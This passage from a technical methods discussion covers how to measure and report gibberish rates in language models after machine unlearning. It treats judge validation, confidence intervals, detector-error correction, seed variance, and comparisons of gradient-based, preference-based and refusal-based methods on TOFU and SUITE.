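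The judge made 15 errors in 200 checked answers, or 7.5%, but its estimated error rate on the full set of 2,000 is just under 3%. The rates differ because the sample includes every answer the judge flagged for method B but only one in 19 of those it passed. To correct for this, the evaluator has to scale each group up to its full size. For method A, one false alarm in 50 flagged answers becomes 16 in 800, and three misses in 50 passed answers become 12 in 200. For method B, the 10 false alarms stay at 10, and the single miss in 50 passed answers becomes 19 in 950. The total is 57 errors in 2,000 answers.

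The scaled-up figures also show how the errors affect each method:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish rate according to the judge | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Estimated rate according to people | 79.6% | 5.9% |
| Share of readable answers that the judge flagged | 7.8% | 1.1% |
| Share of gibberish answers that the judge missed | 1.5% | 32% |

For method B, the two gibberish rates are close only because the false alarms and the misses partly cancel. The judge missed about a third of the gibberish, so it would be a poor tool for finding individual broken answers. The estimated rate also depends heavily on one missed answer. If people had found two misses instead of one among the answers the judge passed, the estimate would have been 7.8%. An evaluator should check more of those answers, since each one checked stands for 19 others.

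Answers need separate treatment when the judge returns neither YES nor NO. In the RGQ comparisons, the judge gave an invalid verdict about 1.5% of the time, and Peleg and colleagues discarded those cases. Discarding them is riskier when measuring gibberish, because a long run of broken text could cause an invalid verdict, and the discarded answers would then be gibberish more often than the rest. There should be few enough of these answers for people to label by hand.

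If the judge does badly, its errors usually suggest what to change. The evaluator can add a line to the instructions if the judge wrongly flags answers that reached the length cap, or add a repetition rule if it misses loops. The evaluator should then test the revised judge on a fresh sample, since a prompt adjusted to fix 15 known errors will look better on those 15 than it really is. The judge also needs a new test if its underlying model changes. Mekala and colleagues give the exact version of their judge, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, so others can tell whether an earlier validation still applies.

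## Calculating the rate and its uncertainty

Once a detector has flagged the answers, the gibberish rate is a simple percentage. If it flags $k$ of $n$ collected responses,

$$\text{gibberish rate} = 100\% \times \frac{k}{n}.$$

The measured rate can still be far from the true rate because the evaluator asked only some of the possible questions, training is partly random, and detectors misclassify some outputs. Each source of error needs a separate calculation.

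### Intervals for 400 prompts

TOFU's 10% task has 400 forget questions. If a detector flags 94 of the answers, the rate is 23.5%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beside every evaluation score. For a proportion $p$ it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.235 \times 0.765}{400}} = 0.021.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 4.2 percentage points, so it runs from 19.3% to 27.7%.

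Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unwritten set, and the interval is for the rate across that larger set. With greedy decoding, 23.5% is the exact rate for these 400 questions. But TOFU's questions are about invented authors, so the results matter only for what they suggest about other people and other questions.

The formula breaks down near zero. If the detector flags nothing, the standard error is 0 and the interval has no width, as if the evaluator were certain that the model never produces gibberish. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval instead, which stays between 0% and 100% and keeps a sensible width:

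| Flagged answers | Rate | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 of 400 | 23.5% | 19.3% to 27.7% | 19.6% to 27.9% |
| 2 of 400 | 0.5% | -0.2% to 1.2% | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| 0 of 400 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.0% |
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% |

When there are no flagged answers, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) upper limit is easy to calculate by hand. It is the rate at which a run of $n$ clean answers would have a probability of only 2.5%:

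$$1 - 0.025^{1/400} = 0.9\%.$$

TOFU's 1% task has 40 questions, so by the same calculation, a reported 0% there is compatible with a true gibberish rate of up to 8.8%.

Miller considers the normal interval good enough when there are many questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that with 100 simulated answers, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. This disagreement hardly matters for gibberish rates in the middle of the range, but the Wilson interval is clearly better near 0% or 100%, where many unlearning methods end up.

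### Resampling by author

Both intervals assume that the answers are independent. In TOFU, the 400 questions cover 20 authors, with 20 questions each. If a model breaks down whenever it reads a certain author's name, most of its answers about that author will be gibberish, and each additional one will add little information.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for this loss of information. With $m$ answers per group and a correlation of $\rho$ between answers in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + \rho(m-1)$. For 94 flagged answers out of 400, this gives:

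| Correlation within an author | Equivalent number of independent answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | ±4.2 points |
| 0.1 | 138 | ±7.1 points |
| 0.3 | 60 | ±10.8 points |
| 1 | 20 | ±18.6 points |

Nobody seems to have published this correlation for gibberish on TOFU. In other tests with grouped questions, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.1 to 3 times the simple one.

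An evaluator who has the individual answers can calculate the standard error directly. With $C$ authors and equal numbers of questions, it depends only on how much each author's rate $r_c$ differs from the overall rate $r$:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{author}} = \frac{1}{C}\sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{C}(r_c - r)^2}.$$

Suppose two authors have 14 gibberish answers each, four have 9, six have 4, six have 1 and two have none. The total is still 94, but the standard error is now 4.8 points and the interval is ±9.5 points, more than twice as wide as before.

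Resampling gives a similar result and also works for more complicated measures. The evaluator draws 20 authors at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the rate over all the answers about them. After 10,000 repetitions, the interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of the rates. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, includes a function that resamples whole groups this way.

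Twenty authors is a small sample for either method. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. A small-sample correction (using a $t$ distribution with 19 degrees of freedom) widens the interval in the example to about ±10.4 points. The 1% task has only two authors, so resampling can produce just three combinations and the interval means very little. Bowyer and colleagues used a Bayesian model that gives each group its own rate and got accurate intervals from small grouped samples, although their main simulations drew the data from that same model.

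The same problem arises when an evaluator collects several answers to one question or asks it in several wordings. SUITE's thousands of answers per topic come from only 25 facts, so the facts are the natural unit to resample. Repeated answers help a little. In Miller's example, where the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a second answer to each question reduces the variance by a third, but further repeats can never bring the total reduction above two thirds.

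### Comparing two methods on the same prompts

When two methods answer the same questions, the evaluator should calculate the difference for each question before finding the standard error. Suppose method A gives gibberish on 94 of 400 questions and method B on 74, including 62 on which both do. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated gives a difference of 5.0 ± 5.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Pairing them gives 5.0 ± 3.2 points, because the questions on which both methods fail cancel out. Both intervals ignore the grouping of questions by author, so a careful comparison would resample authors and keep the two methods' answers to each question paired.

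### Training seeds

An interval calculated over prompts applies to only one trained model. Repeating the training with a different random seed (the number that sets, for example, the order of the training examples) may produce a model with a very different gibberish rate.

*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) distinguishes the seed for training the original model from the seed for unlearning it. Its experiment used a small Llama model trained on TOFU with five different seeds, with each version unlearned once. For some methods, including gradient ascent, scores for forgetting and general ability covered nearly the full range of possible outcomes. The experiment did not measure gibberish, but the gibberish rate for these methods probably varies between training seeds too. Longer unlearning may increase the variation. In *On the Impossibility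 of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), the likelihood of the unlearned text differed little between four seeds at first, then more with each step.

Papers should therefore give the rate for every seed. If three seeds give 20%, 24% and 27%, the average is 23.7% and the standard deviation is 3.5 points. With so few seeds, the 95% interval for the average is about ±8.7 points. This interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. All three models answered questions about the same 20 authors, so adding seeds doesn't show how the method would do on other authors, and the 1,200 pooled answers are far from independent.

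Pairing runs by seed also helps. Tang and Khanna ran a method with and without their added training term on three seeds and reported the change within each pair. One of their measures, how quickly forgotten answers return after retraining, changed by -0.101 ± 0.032 and fell for every seed, which is more convincing than two separate averages.

### A spread of zero in the DareU results

Lu and colleagues average their results over three seeds and report NPO's gibberish rate on TOFU as 23.58 ± 0.00. Taken literally, this means that all three models had the same rate.

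That is impossible if each seed has 400 responses. One response changes a seed's rate by 0.25 percentage points, so three identical rates would average 23.50% or 23.75%. The printed average fits 283 flagged responses out of 1,200, which cannot be split equally among three seeds. The closest split is 94, 94 and 95, which gives a standard deviation of 0.14 points, so the printed 0.00 cannot be a standard deviation in percentage points. DareU's own entry, 4.08 ± 0.00, has the same problem, since it fits 49 flagged responses out of 1,200.

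Lu and colleagues may have calculated the spread as a fraction and the rate as a percentage. A standard deviation of 0.0014 would then appear as 0.00, as would anything below half a percentage point. Or they may have pooled the responses from all seeds and calculated a single rate, which leaves no spread to report. Pooling seems more likely because they report SCRUB's gibberish rate as 45.25 ± 0.00, while its ROUGE-L recall on the same forget questions was 0.268 ± 0.226. SCRUB's three models therefore behaved very differently, and it would be surprising if their gibberish rates agreed to within half a point. The averages may well be right, but the spread between seeds is unknown.

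### Correcting for detector errors

More prompts and seeds narrow the interval, but they do not remove errors that the detector makes consistently. Two numbers describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of gibberish answers that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of readable answers that it passes. If the true rate is $\theta$, the observed rate $p$ combines correct flags with false alarms:

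$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97, an observed rate of 5% becomes

$$\frac{0.05 + 0.97 - 1}{0.95 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.02}{0.92} = 2.2\%.$$

More than half of the outputs flagged as gibberish were false alarms. At higher observed rates, the correction gets smaller and eventually changes direction, so 23.5% becomes 22.3%, but 80% becomes 83.7%. An observed rate of 2% would become negative, because false alarms alone should produce 3%. The usual practice is to report such a result as 0%.

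Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and statisticians have long used it for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Ordinary 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction works only if the judge is better than chance, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

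The corrected rate has a wider interval, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. With $m_1$ labelled gibberish answers and $m_0$ labelled readable ones, and writing $s_1$ for sensitivity and $s_0$ for specificity, the approximate variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1}}{(s_0+s_1-1)^2}.$$

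Suppose the 5% came from 400 answers, and people labelled 100 gibberish answers and 100 readable ones. With Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval around the corrected 2.2% runs from 0% to 6.2%. About three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity. Labelling 1,000 readable answers instead of 100 would lower the upper end to 5.2%. Their rule for dividing a fixed number of labels gives about 15 readable answers for each gibberish one.

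If a method almost never produces gibberish, it is better to have people read a random sample than to use a judge. For a judge that is right 97% of the time on both kinds of answer, their formula implies that the corrected estimate is more precise than a human count with the same number of labels only if the true rate is between about 3.4% and 96.6%.

Measuring the judge's errors once and reusing the result for every unlearning method can reverse a comparison, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for another's. When the judge's errors differ like this, applying the same correction to both models can make the worse model appear better with high statistical confidence.

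The invented methods A and B in the discussion of judge validation have the same problem, since the judge flagged readable answers about seven times as often for method A as for method B. Correcting method B's observed 5% with method A's error rates would give a negative rate, which would be reported as 0%, although people put the rate at 5.9%.

Fiedler got steadier comparisons from a different estimator, PPI++, which starts with an estimate from the human labels for each model and refines it using the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers. Lee and colleagues object that such estimators become biased if the share of gibberish in the labelled sample differs from that in the full set. Both points seem right. PPI++ suits a random sample of each method's own answers, while the Rogan-Gladen correction can use labels from elsewhere if the judge's error rates stay the same.

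A single resampling procedure can account for uncertainty from both the choice of prompts and the detector's errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one for a judge that decided whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. In each of 10,000 repetitions, it resampled whole papers, drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity from their estimated distributions, and applied the correction. On TOFU, the procedure would resample authors instead of papers.

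### Cleanness Indistinguishability

Mekala and colleagues use a statistical test to compare an unlearned model with the retrained one. Cleanness Indistinguishability takes the gibberish classifier's clean probability for every forget answer from each model and applies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the two sets of scores. For every possible score $w$, the test compares the share of answers at or below $w$ in the unlearned model, $F_u(w)$, with the share in the retrained model, $F_r(w)$. The test statistic is the largest gap:

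$$D = \max_w |F_u(w) - F_r(w)|.$$

The reported value is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of scores came from the same distribution. Mekala and colleagues regard values well above 0.05 as a sign that the two models are nearly indistinguishable in text quality. This test uses text that the models generate, unlike TOFU's forget quality test, which Cho, Hwang and colleagues criticize for depending on the choice of reference answers in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth*.

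A low p-value is evidence that the scores differ, but it doesn't show how much gibberish there is or which model produced more. On the 10% task, the original model had a p-value of 0.00017 before any unlearning, although the language model judge accepted all its answers. Its average clean probability was only slightly below the retrained model's, but 400 answers were enough for the test to detect that harmless difference.

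With enough data, the test will detect almost any difference. In a credit scoring example from *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), men made up 50% of one sample of 100,000 clients and 50.5% of another, and the p-value was 0.0015.

A high p-value is weak evidence when there are few answers. Suppose the retrained model produces no gibberish, and the unlearned model's scores match the retrained model's except for some gibberish answers at the bottom. Then $D$ equals the gibberish rate. With 400 answers per model, the unlearned model could produce 38 gibberish answers (9.5%) and still have a p-value above 0.05. With the 40 answers of the 1% task, it could produce 12 (30%).

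The original model's p-values rise as expected on the smaller tasks, from 0.00017 on the 10% task to 0.052 on the 5% task and 1.0 on the 1% task. Sample size may not be the only reason, since the average scores of the original and retrained models were also closer on the smaller tasks. The p-values are approximate because the test assumes independent answers, but the answers come in groups of 20 per author.

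Averaging p-values over seeds can also hide large differences between models. NPO's mean p-value on the 1% task was 0.44 ± 0.48 over three seeds. Since p-values lie between 0 and 1, one seed must have been close to 1 and another below 0.2, so the average describes none of the models well. Reporting $D$ for each seed along with its p-value would be more useful, because $D$ measures the size of the difference and does not automatically become more extreme as the number of answers grows.

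## Gibberish rates of gradient-based, preference-based and refusal-based methods

Three studies have compared enough unlearning methods to show how much gibberish rates vary between methods: Mekala et al. (2024), Lu et al. (2026) and Peleg et al. (2026). Their results seem at first to conflict. Gradient difference, for example, has a gibberish rate of 0% in one study and 94.1% in another.

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the rate:

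| | Lu and colleagues | Peleg and colleagues | Mekala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-3-3B, Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B |
| Material to forget | 400 TOFU questions | 25 real facts on each of four topics | 40, 200 or 400 TOFU questions |
| Passes over the forget set | 1 to 3 for most methods | Usually 20 | 10 |
| Basis for choosing settings | "Best unlearning performance" over four learning rates | Forgetting, retained knowledge and quality of everyday answers | Forgetting and performance outside the forget set |
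| Detector | Not named | Language model judge | Classifier average, and a judge that also rejects contradictions |

In all three, the developers chose training settings for goals other than limiting gibberish on the forget questions. A method with a high rate might therefore have produced less gibberish with gentler settings.

### TOFU results from the DareU study

Lu and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU's 10% task. SCRN uses the curvature of the loss to choose its steps, and fine-tuning only continues training on the retain set. (The spread they print beside each average cannot be right, so only the averages are usable.)

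| Method | Gibberish rate |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% |
| SCRUB | 45.25% |
| NPO | 23.58% |
| SCRN | 10.75% |
| DareU | 4.08% |
| Gradient difference | 0% |
| IDK | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 0% |

The original and retrained models also scored 0%. The fine-tuning result means little, because that model had hardly forgotten anything. Its ROUGE-L recall on the forget questions was 0.772, compared with 0.908 for the original model and 0.381 for the retrained one.

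The most informative comparison is between gradient ascent and gradient difference, which both used a learning rate of 0.00015 and made one pass over the same 400 questions. The main difference was that gradient difference also trained on retain examples, which lowered the gibberish rate from 100% to 0%. Gradient difference also reduced recall on the forget questions to 0.419, close to the retrained model's recall, so its output did not stay readable simply because the model was unchanged.

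Comparing NPO with gradient difference here is probably unfair to NPO, which looks worse but seems to have had no retain term. Lu and colleagues describe their version as using only forget examples, and its recall on the retain set was 0.318, compared with 0.601 for gradient difference. Plain gradient ascent is a closer match, and NPO produced far less gibberish than gradient ascent did, despite making three passes instead of one.

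The 0% for gradient difference may not hold in other setups. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues put 400 paraphrases of forget examples into the retain set, so the two parts of the loss sometimes conflicted. After gradient difference, recall on the forget questions was 0.003, compared with 0.039 for the IDK model, which was refusing to answer. Lu and colleagues give no gibberish rate for this experiment, but answers that share so few words with the reference are probably broken or blank.

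The researchers suggest that DareU's gibberish rate may be low because a training term holds the model close to its original predictions on retain examples. They varied the weight of this term in a separate test but did not measure gibberish there, so this explanation is untested.

### SUITE results for three models

Peleg and colleagues started with ten methods and took the best five to the full SUITE test. Besides gradient difference and NPO, these were:

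- **PDU**, the constrained optimization method, which adjusts the balance between forgetting and retaining as it trains.
- **JensUn**, which trains the model towards the answer "No idea". It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
- **JensUn++**, their own revision of JensUn, which trains the model towards a full sentence such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."

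Each method was tested in a sequential setting, where the model unlearned the four topics one after another, and a joint setting, where it unlearned them all at once. The table gives the gibberish rate on forget questions, averaged over topics.

| Method | Llama, sequential | Ministral, sequential | Qwen, sequential | Llama, joint | Ministral, joint | Qwen, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
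| Gradient difference | 84.1% | 94.1% | 30.2% | 32.0% | 54.7% | 16.1% |
| PDU | 79.6% | 58.0% | 91.8% | 56.5% | 8.7% | 38.1% |
| JensUn | 77.2% | 73.2% | 91.9% | 82.5% | 90.3% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 12.8% | 30.2% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| JensUn++ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Gradient difference, PDU and NPO all produced less gibberish in the joint setting than in the sequential setting, on every model. The difference was often large. For PDU on Ministral, the gibberish rate was 58.0% in the sequential setting and 8.7% in the joint setting. The total amount of training was about the same in both settings, so the difference probably comes from the order. In the sequential setting, each new round of unlearning changes a model that earlier rounds have already damaged, and the later rounds do not repair its answers about earlier topics.

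One sample answer fits this explanation. After all four rounds, a gradient difference model answered a harmless question about the friend who went to India with Steve Jobs by repeating the word "space". The word presumably came from the first topic, the Challenger space shuttle.

The rates for individual topics fit it less clearly. For Llama in the sequential setting, they were:

| Method | Challenger (first) | Salem (second) | Steve Jobs (third) | Britney Spears (last) |
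|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 98.2% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 72.2% |
| PDU | 85.2% | 79.3% | 77.6% | 76.5% |
| JensUn | 83.8% | 60.5% | 90.2% | 74.5% |
| NPO | 23.0% | 27.8% | 38.5% | 12.0% |

The last topic had the lowest rate for three of the four methods, as one would expect if later rounds add to the damage. But NPO and JensUn had their highest rates on the third topic. Peleg and colleagues always used the same topic order, so an apparent effect of position could be due to the subject instead. Running the topics in reverse order would separate the two effects.

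Each reported rate is a single value for one model and setting, with no measure of spread across training seeds. Differences of a few points, such as 77.2% against 79.6%, are therefore too small to rank methods.

### Text Cleanness and Forget Utility by method

Mekala and colleagues did not publish a gibberish rate, but their two scores limit what it could be. Each cell of the next table gives Text Cleanness, from the classifier, followed by Forget Utility, from the language model judge.

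| Method | Llama-2, 1% task | Llama-2, 5% task | Llama-2, 10% task | Llama-3.2, 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
| Retrained model | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.45 / 0.56 | 0.22 / 0.14 | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.11 / 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.16 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.01 |
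| NPO | 0.95 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.35 | 0.72 / 0.20 | 0.41 / 0.26 |
| IdkPO | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.66 | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.46 / 0.63 |
| AltPO | 0.95 / 0.83 | 0.91 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.86 |

IdkPO trains towards refusals, and AltPO towards invented answers.

To compare these scores with the rates from the other studies, suppose that an answer is gibberish if its clean probability is below 0.5, and that the judge never accepts gibberish. Each pair of scores then allows only a certain range of gibberish rates:

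| Method | Llama-2, 1% task | Llama-2, 5% task | Llama-2, 10% task | Llama-3.2, 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 10–44% | 56–86% | 0–3% | 78–100% |
| Gradient difference | 78–95% | 0–49% | 68–99% | 94–99% |
| NPO | 0–10% | 0–58% | 0–56% | 18–74% |
| IdkPO | 0% | 0–34% | 0–35% | 8–37% |
| AltPO | 0–10% | 0–17% | 0–12% | 0–14% |

The ranges are wide and are affected by the faults of both detectors. The ranges still show that gradient difference produced mostly gibberish in three of the four settings, one of which used the same kind of model and the same 400 questions as the DareU study.

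The classifier and the judge disagree most about NPO on the 10% task. Its Text Cleanness of 0.72 means the classifier could rate at most 56% of the answers as more likely broken than clean, while the judge rejected 80%. So at least 24% of the answers passed the classifier but failed the judge. Most of these were probably readable but contradicted the question, for example by changing a name.

That conclusion depends on a figure that Mekala and colleagues report inconsistently. Their main results give NPO a Forget Utility of 0.20 on this task, but a later comparison of loss functions gives 0.52 for what appears to be the same experiment. At 0.52, the judge would have rejected only 48% of the answers, and the two detectors might have rejected mostly the same ones. The appendix repeats the 0.20, with a small spread over three seeds, so 0.20 is better supported.

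On the 10% task, the judge accepted 97% of gradient ascent's answers as fluent, but the model failed TOFU's forget quality test, which gives a p-value for whether the unlearned and retrained models could be the same. Mekala and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as success, and gradient ascent scored 0.00000024. The model had barely forgotten the authors in any useful sense, yet its utility outside the forget set fell from 0.62 to 0.35. Its fluent output therefore gives no reason to think that gradient ascent can forget cleanly.

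### Degeneration rates on other scales

Rates from two other studies should not be ranked with these. The degenerate rate in Ling and colleagues' RA² study can miss word salad, and Yu and colleagues' degeneration rate includes readable text in the wrong format. The 1.8% that Ling and colleagues report for RMU-LAT also comes from questions outside the material to be forgotten, so it is weak evidence of the method's rate on forget prompts.

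### Why gradient difference ranges from 0% to 94%

The choice of detector explains little of this range. Almost any gibberish test would flag word loops like "space space space". The unnamed detector in the DareU study seems to have been strict, since it flagged a readable list of book titles. It is therefore unlikely to have missed much gibberish from gradient difference.

The results in SUITE alone span most of the range. Gibberish rates for gradient difference ran from 16.1% to 94.1% with the same judge and questions, depending on the model and on whether it unlearned the topics together or one after another. Some of that variation may come from tuning, because Peleg and colleagues searched for settings separately on each model.

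The amount of repetition in training better explains the gap between the studies. The DareU study used gradient difference to train on each forget question once, while Mekala and colleagues used ten passes. SUITE's training set contains each fact about 18 times in different wordings, so 20 passes train against it about 360 times. Because the forget part of the loss is unbounded, each further repetition can do more damage.

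The number of training examples matters less by itself. Gradient difference produced at least 78% gibberish, if the classifier is right, after ten passes over the 40 questions in TOFU's 1% task, but none after one pass over 400 questions, although both experiments used 400 training examples. Training against the same few answers ten times may be worse than training against many answers once. Other differences between the two experiments, including the learning rate, could also have contributed.

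Gibberish rates may also depend on how the model learned the material. A TOFU model learned about its invented authors in a few passes of fine-tuning, while a SUITE model was probably trained on thousands of documents about the Challenger disaster. Removing knowledge of the disaster may take a larger change to the weights and do more damage to the model. Nobody has tested this by unlearning both kinds of knowledge from the same model with the same settings.

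The wording of the questions probably has the opposite effect. SUITE averages over paraphrases and indirect questions that the model did not see during unlearning, while TOFU's forget questions are the ones used in training. If the damage were concentrated on familiar wording, the TOFU rates would be higher.

A larger change of subject can greatly change the gibberish rate, though. Peleg and colleagues got readable answers from PDU every time on the ten unrelated questions containing the word "Challenger", where RMU produced only gibberish. On questions about the disaster itself, PDU's gibberish rate was 85.2% after full sequential training. The two PDU results come from models with different training, so the comparison is loose, but a test on neighbouring questions alone would have missed most of PDU's gibberish.

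### Learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights. Its effect is easiest to see in the SUITE experiments that Peleg and colleagues used to choose settings. They used NPO to unlearn the Challenger disaster from Llama at four learning rates, with equal weight on forgetting and retaining. For these runs, they recorded the entropy score and Relative Generation Quality for everyday requests (higher is better for both), but not a gibberish rate.

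| Learning rate | Entropy score | Relative Generation Quality | Equivalent share of one-word loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 752 | – | 0% |
| 0.000005 | 725 | 44.9% | 4% |
| 0.000008 | 624 | 37.4% | 17% |
| 0.00001 | 551 | 31.5% | 27% |
| 0.00002 | 209 | 9.4% | 72% |

The last column is a rough conversion of entropy into the share of broken answers. It assumes that each broken answer is a single repeated word, with an entropy of 0, and that all other answers are as varied as before. The true share could be higher because real broken answers usually keep some variety, or lower if many readable answers became more monotonous.

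Raising the learning rate fourfold changed NPO's output from nearly normal text to severe repetition. The prompts were everyday requests unrelated to the Challenger, so the collapse had spread well beyond the forget set. NPO's bounded loss does not prevent large steps from damaging the model early in training.

Doubling the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00002 cut the share of facts that the model still revealed from 16% to 4%, so an evaluator who tuned only for forgetting would have picked the higher rate, which badly damaged the model. Peleg and colleagues avoided this by aiming for a Relative Generation Quality of at least 40%. Their final NPO model for this topic used a learning rate of 0.000008 and put more weight on the retain set.

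Other methods had different safe ranges of learning rates. PDU's entropy score fell from 734 to 292 as the learning rate rose from 0.000001 to 0.000008. Gradient difference still scored 698 at its highest tested rate, 0.000001, and JensUn++ stayed above 730 at every rate tested. Comparing every method at the same learning rate would mostly show which methods that rate suits.

Learning rates are also hard to compare between studies. In the DareU experiments, Lu and colleagues used a rate of 0.00015, 300 times the rate that Peleg and colleagues settled on for gradient difference with Llama. But Lu and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices (LoRA), which usually need a much higher rate than the full set of weights, so the factor of 300 doesn't mean that their updates were 300 times as destructive.

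### Retain loss

More weight on the retain set made NPO's output less repetitive. At a learning rate of 0.000008, raising the retain weight from 0.5 to 5 increased the entropy score from 516 to 678 and Relative Generation Quality from 23.7% to 46.0%.

The content of the retain set may also matter. At a learning rate of 0.00002, NPO scored 209 with the full SUITE training data but only 81 with the simplified version. The simplified version has no general-knowledge questions or harmless uses of "Challenger". It also changes the forget questions, so the retain set may not fully explain the difference.

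In the DareU results, adding a retain term to gradient ascent reduced its gibberish rate from 100% to 0%. Mekala and colleagues found a less consistent effect. In their experiments, gradient ascent with a retain term (gradient difference) had higher Text Cleanness than gradient ascent alone on the 5% task, but lower Text Cleanness in the other three settings.

Their tuning probably explains the contradiction. They chose settings using a combination of forget quality and utility outside the forget set. A retain term protects that utility, so the search could pick harsher settings with no penalty for damaging the answers to forget questions. On the 10% task, gradient difference kept a utility of 0.64, slightly above the original model's 0.62, but the judge accepted only 1% of its answers to forget questions. At fixed settings a retain term should still help, as it did in the DareU study. When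 developers tune each method separately, they may lose that benefit by choosing settings that forget more strongly.

### Forget-set size

NPO got worse as the forget set grew. On Llama-2, its Forget Utility fell from 0.65 on the 1% task to 0.35 and then 0.20 on the two larger tasks, and its Text Cleanness fell from 0.95 to about 0.7. IdkPO's Forget Utility fell from a perfect score on the 1% task to about 0.65 on the two larger ones.

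Mekala and colleagues made ten passes over every forget set, so larger sets also meant more training steps. Training on 400 questions involved ten times as many examples as training on 40. The decline could come from having more to forget, from more training, or from both.

The gradient-based methods show no such trend. Gradient ascent had a Forget Utility of 0.56, 0.14 and 0.97 on the three tasks, and gradient difference had 0.05, 0.51 and 0.01. Choosing settings separately for each task probably outweighed any effect of size. The results on the smallest task are also less precise, since each of its 40 answers is 2.5% of the total.

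### The effect of an unbounded loss

It is hard to isolate the effect of the loss itself, because most comparisons change several things at once. Mekala and colleagues came closest with variants of AltPO on the 10% task. All of them trained the model towards the same kind of invented answers, but they treated the original answers differently:

| Treatment of the original answer | Text Cleanness |
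|---|---|
| No push against it | 0.94 |
| Push with a bounded DPO loss (AltPO) | 0.94 |
| Push with the unbounded loss from gradient ascent | 0.50 |

The unbounded version had a readable replacement for every forgotten answer but still produced a lot of broken text. The replacements did not offset a loss that kept rewarding the model for making the old answer less likely. The same variant scored 0.90 with only one invented answer per question, so the damage also depended on other choices. The five-answer version is the fairer comparison with AltPO, which also used five answers per question.

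### Why JensUn runs on into nonsense

JensUn's gibberish rates in SUITE, 73% to 92%, are on average the highest of any method, even though it trains the model to refuse and so ought to produce readable refusals. The sample answers suggest that the problem is repetition of text starting with "no". Asked about an adviser to Steve Jobs, one model wrote "Novalisnovalisnovalis". Asked about Britney Spears, it began with "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani" and repeated the phrase. Other answers were just "no" repeated.

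Nearly all of these answers start with the first syllable of "No idea" and then diverge from it. The model seems to have learned only how to begin the refusal. After an unusual opening, it has to predict the next token in a context its training barely covered, and it can easily fall into a loop.

JensUn++ almost eliminated gibberish, but it made many changes at once. Peleg and colleagues tested some of them by removing one at a time. The gibberish rate was 0.1% without loss balancing, and 0.0% when they removed the pairing of forget and retain examples or either of two changes that teach the model to refuse after a partial answer. None of these changes was necessary for readable output in this test, which covered only the Challenger topic on Llama.

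All of these versions still used a full-sentence refusal. For Llama, the sentence is based on how the original model declines to answer. The wording of the refusal is therefore the most likely explanation, because a sentence close to the model's usual style is easier to learn and complete than an abrupt "No idea". Another possible explanation is the new loss weighting, which gives half of the total weight to the first token. Training JensUn++ towards "No idea" would help to separate the two, but Peleg and colleagues don't report such a test.

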